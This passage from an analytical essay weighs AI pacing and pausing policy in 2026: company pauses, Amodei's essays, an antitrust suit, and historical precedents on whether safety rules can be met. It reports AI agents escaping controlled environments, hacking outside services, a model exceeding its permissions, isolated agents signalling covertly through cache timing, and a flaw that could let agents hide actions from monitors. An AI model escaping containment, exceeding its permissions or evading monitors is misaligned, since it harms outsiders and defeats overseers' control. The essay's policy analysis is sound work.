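Any of these can be a reasonable correction. Turning a duty into a recommendation is fair if the company shows why the measure achieves little when only one company takes it. A condition about rivals is fair if someone, preferably not the company that benefits, can observe whether it has been met.

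Some tasks belong to governments, because no company can bind its competitors or run a counterintelligence service. But a company that leaves a task to governments should help them get it done. In March, Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic's efforts on regulation fell short of what its own argument called for. In June, the company published a proposal for mandatory testing and promised substantial money to support it, which partly answers their complaint.

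The government must also be willing to take on the task, and its willingness can change quickly. In February, Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate." A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. President Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax," can still veto a bill. Even so, the political climate of February is no longer a good reason for any decision, and the situations in Anthropic's appendix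 depend only on rivals, not on politics.

Postponement is easiest to defend when it has a date or a trigger. Amodei wrote in June that stricter rules might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon," if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but he didn't say how anyone would know when that had happened. A nearer goal is a good substitute if it leads toward the original one, as security research might. Anthropic published the industry-wide standard beside its own plan, which at least lets readers see how far apart the two are.

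### Showing that it can be done

Anthropic's theory of how one company can influence the rest is the "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says this means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market pressure to spread them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

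This is partly sound as an argument about feasibility. If one company runs a safeguard and stays in business, its rivals can no longer say that doing so is impossible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. Some of them might have written such policies anyway, and Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollection. An example also works only for measures that one company can take alone, which excludes treaties.

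A developer that weakens its policy can also set an example. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. Karnofsky has observed that governments can much more easily require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. When the company best known for promising to pause concludes that it can't keep that promise, legislators may conclude that no company could, which would make a law requiring pauses less likely.

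### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the remedies did not include a slowdown. Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable." He argued that if companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. Because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal, he wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop."

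The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed. He thinks the two sides could verify and enforce a mutual slowdown. He says this would probably be substantially harder than enforcing the easiest arms control treaties, but that some versions would be very easy to enforce, such as an agreement that each side destroy a large fraction of its computing power. He doesn't expect governments to have the political will, though he thinks a reasonable US government would pursue such a deal strongly. He wishes Amodei would distinguish more clearly between what governments should do and what he expects them to do. Greenblatt doesn't give a detailed inspection design, and Amodei didn't show that inspections would fail.

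Another reader noticed that Amodei tells pessimists about AI not to trust tidy theories of how an unprecedented technology will behave, yet is very sure how unprecedented negotiations would go. The same reader estimated how much time a limit on computing power might gain. Suppose the computation in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as effective. Together they multiply progress by 13.5 a year. If governments froze the size of training runs and only algorithms improved, five years of progress would take

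5 × ln 13.5 / ln 3 ≈ 12 years.

This assumes that both trends continue and that every country complies. AI systems that speed up research on algorithms would shorten the delay, so the gain could be much smaller than seven years.

By June, Amodei thought more was possible. He wrote that earlier proposals, such as laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible." He now wanted outside testing to be compulsory and the government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane. His reasons were that Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity, and that a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to action.

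The September essay called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. It also asked companies to admit embedded evaluators (outsiders with access similar to employees') and asked the United States to seek safety coordination with China. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that build their own successors. He also reported that Anthropic had taken some first steps itself, including delaying its next model by at least six weeks. Yet he wrote that he still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable."

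One can read these essays as consistently distinguishing between pausing and pacing. On this reading, Amodei has always opposed a pause because it would let authoritarian states catch up, but has always favored pacing, which uses up part of a lead that export controls protect. In January, he was already hoping that such a lead would give democracies a buffer to build AI more carefully.

But the January essay also dismissed a substantial slowdown, including one that democracies arranged by agreement or by law, which is close to what he proposed in September. Unless he means only a slight slowdown, he changed his view of slowing but not of pausing. He mostly cites evidence about danger and public opinion, not about whether China would cooperate, although by November he could welcome a new hotline between the two countries for AI incidents. The change could still be rational, since greater danger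 can justify restraint even without more trust, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

His reasons for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first bears on feasibility, and it assumes that those states would not join a pause. The other two concern desirability. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. So he thinks his own company could stop, and presumably means that a pause by everyone is infeasible.

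His legal proposals make pacing harder to distinguish from pausing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. If each generation takes 180 days to build and the next can't begin until the wait is over, a 90-day wait cuts the number of generations per year by a third. If AI shortens the building time to 30 days, the same wait cuts the number by three quarters. The effect would be smaller in practice because companies could keep working with older models during the wait.

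Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. A developer that failed to meet them would have to pause until it did. This requirement resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but the law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals. Representative Greg Casar, who is preparing a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently, thinks even this doesn't go far enough, because it would slow the development of AI that people can't control rather than forbid it.

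## What the training pauses and release delays of 2026 showed

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, before any law required it. Most of these pauses affected either pretraining or reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In RL, it practices tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

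| When it began | What the company held back | For how long | Its reason | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: release of its model Mythos | About four months | Danger of a public release | Anthropic |
| July | OpenAI: some research runs in which models could execute code | Unclear | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | Two weeks | To strengthen security and monitoring | OpenAI |
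| August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | To gather more evidence of safety | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into other organizations | Anthropic |
| September 20 | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had escaped a closed environment | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI; the Wall Street Journal reported it first |
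| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Anthropic, including in its share prospectus |
| November | Anthropic: general release of some new models | Until it detects misuse better | Safeguards below its own standard | Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | To study the model first | Anthropic |

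### Stops that followed accidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately paused some research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. On August 18, it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company then resumed some smaller-scale training but kept its largest planned RL run on hold. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, that hold lasted until August 28.

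OpenAI also cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and gave them a stored copy of the web instead. On September 20, a model got out through an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training again, this time much more broadly, and had teams of its own agents attack its research environments. It resumed training on October 1, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted "11 days".

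The research environments still had a few outside connections, for tasks such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the attacking agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services." Agents that were supposed to be isolated also sent each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed many of the flaws, so this short pause seems to have improved security somewhat. But the agents were testing containment, so their results could not show whether a model would try to escape.

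Anthropic had similar trouble when its models broke into three other organizations during badly configured tests. On August 31, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such stops were a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions."

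Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By August, the company was describing its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. Both accounts may be true, but a company that has just accidentally hacked outsiders has an obvious reason to stop. Its pause is therefore weak evidence of whether it would stop for a risk that had not yet hurt anyone.

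### Planned delays

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on that question. The company shelved the planned October release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters relayed the story from the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI later cited the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* as an example of pacing. As far as outsiders know, the tests caught the problem before the public could use the model.

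Anthropic's longest delay was its hold on Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says the delay is mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

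Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are substantial changes, though Anthropic could have made some of them without moving the training date.

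Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model, though several headlines said it had postponed the release. The later start will probably delay the release too, but not necessarily by the same amount. A separate measure, the hold on general release, applies to "some advanced models," according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Customers could still buy Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on November 9.

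The companies call nearly all of these measures pacing. If pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability, only the 14-day wait clearly qualifies, because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety work but not for research that would make later models more capable. The other measures paused some work or delayed a single run or release, and none of them limited how fast the company could move afterwards.

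### What rivals and investors did

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement," the use of AI models to build better ones.

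So frontier AI kept advancing while Anthropic and OpenAI held work back, but this doesn't show that Google sped up in response. Companies plan and train such models well in advance, and the fourth release came 12 days before Amodei's essay. To show that a delay made a rival speed up, one would need to know what the rival had planned before it heard about the delay.

OpenAI's most visible response came a few hours after the essay, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, issued a statement proposing limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They named no threshold or date.

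Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed. On the day of the essay, the company's shares rose by 7% or 8%. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times figure of 8%, which took the price to $99. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, the most ever in a stock market listing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In its prospectus, filed on October 26, it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

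A disclosed delay of this size did not prevent a very successful listing, but that does not show that investors reward caution. A critical post on the technology blog Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Anyone who had read the prospectus was also aware of the delay beforehand. Nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without it.

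Revenue is even less informative so far. If Anthropic's next model reaches customers late, any lost sales will come in 2027, and it will be hard to separate them from the effects of prices, rival products and growth in demand.

The companies' motives are also in some doubt. During the August lull, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) listed the explanations a cynic might give: the leaders wanted to shut out competitors, wanted to cut wild spending before going public, or had run out of computing power. Siegler also thought they might really be afraid of what they were seeing. If the cynics are right about the spending or the computing power, the companies gave up less by stopping than it appeared, and the stops are weaker evidence of their willingness to make sacrifices.

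A delay by one leading AI company should help the companies behind it. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. If a leading company's next model came six weeks late and the institute kept its own pace, the gap would shrink by nearly a quarter. But Bellamy fears an industry-wide freeze, which would preserve the gap.

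### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" relative to the gaps between the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead used a model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the six-week pretraining delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days and adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

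On this estimate, continued research and development offsets about 95% of the six-week (42-day) delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models and apply what they learn to the big run in January, which should then produce a better model than a run in November would have. Amodei concedes in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research will offset part of the delay, though by no means all of it.

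The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. It estimates that the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

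A simple calculation helps to explain why a wait has more effect later on. Suppose that research speed depends on how good the available models are, and doubles every d days. A company that has to use models w days old then works at

2^(−w/d)

of the speed it could otherwise reach. If the doubling time is 180 days, a 14-day wait leaves the company at 95% of full speed. If the doubling time falls to 30 days, the same wait leaves it at 72%, and a 90-day wait leaves it at about 13%. A wait therefore costs most when people would most want the extra time. This is much cruder than the AI Futures model, and it ignores the way that slower research would itself lengthen the doubling time.

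Some outside evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But METR called the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret.

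The AI Futures figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait are also based on assumptions he calls generous, namely that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might make many small improvements without having to wait. But he would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. Nobody can check the forecasts yet, because the milestones are in the future.

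Lifland also wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does, so low estimates for Anthropic's measures suit his argument. But he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice for longer ones. A delay can also have benefits besides the days gained. Six weeks of work on protecting model weights might prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

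### What outsiders can see

As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule. Outsiders also won't see when pretraining starts. One reader of the forum post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, someone inside would probably blow the whistle.

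The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in one. Even the Tech Trenches writer, who is scornful of Anthropic's motives, accepts for this reason that there was some delay. But the prospectus can't show that the original date was realistic. If Anthropic's engineers would not have been ready until mid-December, half of the six-week delay would have happened anyway.

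The end of OpenAI's September pause posed a similar problem. The company resumed training on October 1 but did not tell the public until October 23, so for three weeks outsiders had good reason to think the pause was still in force. If the pause had been part of an agreement, rivals would have kept honoring it during those weeks even though OpenAI had left.

Checking whether the safeguards are good enough to justify going ahead is also hard. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after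 security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic decides when its own security and alignment are good enough for training to begin. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay does not explain how the company would discover that it could not build AI safely and had to stop. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," though he is arguing for a law.

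These problems look fixable. An embedded evaluator could read the training schedule before a delay and the computing logs after it, and check which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. METR's months inside Anthropic show that a company can admit outside evaluators and keep operating. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. A narrower arrangement might be easier to get, since confirming a start date shouldn't require seeing how the model works.

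### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within hours. They also cite the *Pacing the Frontier* statement from July. They argue that customers would get less for their money if the companies developed AI more slowly than they would under competition.

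The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Even if they won, OpenAI could still pause training and Anthropic could still delay it, because each company made its decision separately. The suit threatens coordinated measures, which are the ones that could address a developer's fear of falling behind. Such legal risk can make an agreement less feasible long before any court rules, if company lawyers tell executives not to discuss the subject with rivals.

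The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Public statements of support on the same day are not obviously an agreement, and Google's four releases that autumn suggest that it hadn't made one. Congress could also remove the obstacle, either by allowing narrow safety discussions, as Amodei asked, or by imposing the same wait on every company, which would leave them nothing to agree on.

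### Longer and international pauses

The pauses of 2026 refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a frontier developer to stop a training run. OpenAI did so at least twice, and Anthropic delayed the start of its next big run although no accident had forced it to. Both companies were still among the leaders afterwards. These cases are good evidence against any executive's claim that a two-week halt for security work would ruin the company.

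The pauses and delays of 2026 are much weaker evidence about a year-long halt than about a short one. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and the gaps between American companies at a few months. A company can therefore take a six-week delay and remain near the front. If it stopped for a year, several rivals could pass it, and its customers and best researchers might leave. In the two-developer game, the lone pacer got 0 because it lost the race. Nobody lost the race in 2026, so we can't learn from that year how bad losing would be or how rivals would behave if they saw a chance to make a competitor lose.

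The companies also chose what to stop and when. They had every reason to choose stops that would do them little harm, and a long pause under a law or treaty would not give them that choice. One also can't estimate the effects of a long pause by multiplying those of a short one. Staff can spend six weeks fixing security flaws, but in a longer pause they may run out of useful safety work that doesn't require a more capable model, or they may find that the hardest problems needed the extra months. Lifland expects the second. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and since the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that China would probably have to join the slowdown.

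He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has also called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. Both ideas depend on how China would respond to an offer, and no such offer accompanied the 2026 pauses and delays.

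An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Amodei wrote in September that any deal with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a violation would not put a country's military survival at risk. OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's six weeks involved no promise to a rival or inspection by one, so they don't show whether two governments could meet either condition.

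## Past predictions that a safety rule could not be met

Long before AI, companies and officials argued that safety rules would be impossible, ruinous or unenforceable. We can now compare their predictions with what happened.

### Cleaner cars, several years late

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by at least 90% by the 1975 model year. Henry Ford II said that his company could not do it and that the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations," according to Time's *Environment*.

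The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, could suspend the limits for one year if the technology wasn't available. He refused to do so in May 1972. The carmakers appealed, and in February 1973 a court told him to reconsider, because wrongly refusing a suspension could do more harm than wrongly granting one. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973) reprints his second ruling. Every manufacturer told him that catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases before they leave the car, weren't ready. Chrysler added that many would fail on the road. But Ford and General Motors thought they could fit them to cars sold in California, about a tenth of the market.

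Ruckelshaus held the carmakers to that. He gave them the extra year, but set limits for California that he thought would require a catalyst on every passenger car. The limits for other states were looser, at about 83% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car, compared with about 95% for the full limits. He expected most models to meet these looser limits without a catalyst. Carmakers would therefore learn to mass-produce catalysts before their whole output depended on them. Time reported that they reacted angrily at once, even though they had won a delay.

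Senator Edmund Muskie (1975), in *Clean Air Act*, put into the Congressional Record a Science article by Constance Holden reporting that General Motors, which had said in 1973 that catalysts on its 1975 models were out of the question, had them on 85% of its cars by March 1975. The company had been detuning its engines to reduce emissions. Catalysts allowed it to tune them for efficiency instead, and the fuel savings more than covered the cost of the device. Even Ruckelshaus had not expected most cars outside California to need catalysts.

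Manufacturers took much longer to meet the full limits. After further extensions, Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the carbon monoxide deadline to 1981, and relaxed the planned limit on nitrogen oxides. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981. Manufacturers introduced a catalyst that controls all three pollutants that same year, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

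The carmakers were wrong that the cuts were out of reach, but they may have been right that they couldn't make them on every model by 1975. The extensions left the second claim untested. Honda said in 1975 that its new engine could already meet all the limits, though most engineers thought the design suited only small cars. When Detroit called the limits infeasible, it partly meant that it couldn't meet them while selling the same large cars.

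### Substitutes for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators, foams and solvents until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later strengthened the treaty to phase CFCs out.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, describe how the US government's 1986 analysis overestimated the cost of restricting CFCs. The analysts didn't foresee that HFC-134a could replace the CFC used in refrigeration. Nobody could make it commercially in 1986, but from 1991 most new American cars had it in their air conditioners. Companies that used CFCs as solvents often switched to other solvents or changed their processes to use less.

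The chemical company DuPont owned patents on several promising substitutes, so it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. A rule is much easier to adopt if a powerful company expects to profit from it. The government's revised 1988 estimate, made after the industry had spent two years looking hard for alternatives, was more accurate.

### California's electric cars

In 1990, California's Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, this meant battery-powered cars. The companies objected that such cars would cost too much and not travel far enough between charges. A panel of battery experts advised the board that better batteries would not be ready in time, and in 1996 the board withdrew the targets for 1998 and 2001. It later weakened the 2003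 target.

The doubters were right that the mandate could not be met in the 1990s, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that electric cars would never sell. They made up roughly a fifth of new cars sold in California in 2023. Much of the progress in batteries came from companies making laptops and phones, though, so it is hard to say how much the mandate contributed.

The mandate was also harder to meet than the emission limits. A catalyst is an extra part on a car that people already want to buy, and manufacturers had prototypes by 1973. The California mandate depended on a better battery that did not yet exist in affordable form. It also depended on drivers choosing a different kind of car, which the board could not make them do even though it could order companies to offer one.

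### How often regulators overestimate costs

Individual cases can't show whether cost predictions are usually too high. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the published version of the 1999 study, compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of their actual costs. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only 3.

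When a rule's total cost came in below the forecast, it was often because the rule achieved less than planned. For example, steel companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. At the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too high about as often as too low.

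Cost forecasts were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Industry had predicted that cutting sulfur dioxide would cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. Power companies could choose the cheapest way to cut emissions, and they found that old boilers could burn much more low-sulfur coal than engineers had expected.

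Harrington and colleagues give several other reasons for the overestimates. Regulators often soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost, and sometimes estimate the highest possible cost instead of the most likely one. They also tend to overlook inventions and simple adjustments. In one forecast, a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

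If an industry's protests delay a rule for several years, engineers have time to find cheaper methods. The industry's original cost estimate then looks like scaremongering, even though it might have been accurate for the original deadline. Delay does not always lower costs, though. Regulators postponed a vehicle inspection program well past its 1992 deadline, and it still cost much more than they had predicted.

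Even an unbiased forecaster would overestimate most of the time if a few rules turned out to be extremely expensive. Suppose a type of rule costs $50 million in nine cases out of ten and $550 million in the tenth. The average is

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 550 = $100 million,

so a forecaster who always predicts the average will be too high nine times out of ten. The count of 14 against 3 therefore doesn't prove that regulators are biased.

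The study is also limited as evidence about infeasibility because it covers rules that governments adopted and leaves out any that they dropped as hopeless. It tests regulators' forecasts, not industry's. The evidence was still thin two decades later. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers peer-reviewed research on 13 major EPA rules. Most of that research examined how companies had complied, and only some examined parts of the cost per unit.

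### Listening for nuclear tests

A treaty between hostile states also needs a way to catch cheating. In July 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to determine whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. According to Richards and Zavales's history of the technical arguments over a comprehensive test ban treaty, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the experts expected little trouble detecting explosions in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder, because their only signals were seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada.

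The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. This network was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 unidentified events a year for inspectors to investigate.

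This agreement soon ran into trouble. The United States had conducted more underground tests that October, in a series called Hardtack II. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a scientific adviser says that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test. In January 1959, American negotiators told the Soviet side that the network would meet the 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge cavity, which would make the signal up to 300 times weaker.

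The White House responded by asking for ways to improve detection without adding manned posts, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. The panel, chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, along with unmanned stations and a large research program. American seismology had been getting about $0.7 million a year from the government. The panel asked for about $18 million a year, and the government provided it. The resulting program, Project Vela, included a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations.

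By 1962, better records had lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The United States, which had once wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, now asked for 8 to 10. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3. President Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

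Seismologists then solved most of the identification problem with a different method. They found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much stronger waves along the surface. By the late 1960s, they could monitor as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year would be ambiguous, but the actual number turned out to be approximately zero.

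One of his errors was about how strong a signal an explosion makes. He apparently used the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons. In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which on this formula meant about 19 kilotons. But rock differs from place to place. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, so the same limit there would have been

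Y = 10^((4.75 − 4.45)/0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 kilotons.

The proposed limit would have restricted Soviet testing far more than the Americans realized.

People changed what was feasible here by paying for research. The early doubts were not foolish, though. The Geneva experts had relied on first motion, which proved very unreliable because background noise often hides it. In 1961, seismologists estimated the depth of a test explosion in New Mexico at 130 kilometers, when it was about 350 meters. Under one Soviet proposal, inspectors would have had to treat the explosion as an earthquake. Researchers also learned a great deal from the underground tests that a complete ban would have prevented. Still, Richards and Zavales think the Geneva network would have performed about ten times better than the United States then required.

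The Berkner panel thought Latter's cavity would probably weaken the signal about tenfold, not 300-fold. The government spent more than the planned $3.2 million trying to prepare a cavity for a small test, and by 1965 it had not started building it. A method of cheating that is sound in theory can still cost too much or take too long to use in secret.

Better detection was not enough to produce a treaty. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, almost 30 years after monitoring reached the standard the United States had wanted. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. This history fits well with the Internet Governance Project's warning that commitment is harder than technology. But the research removed one objection, and the monitoring network built for the 1996 treaty now operates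 even without full ratification.

### Biological weapons

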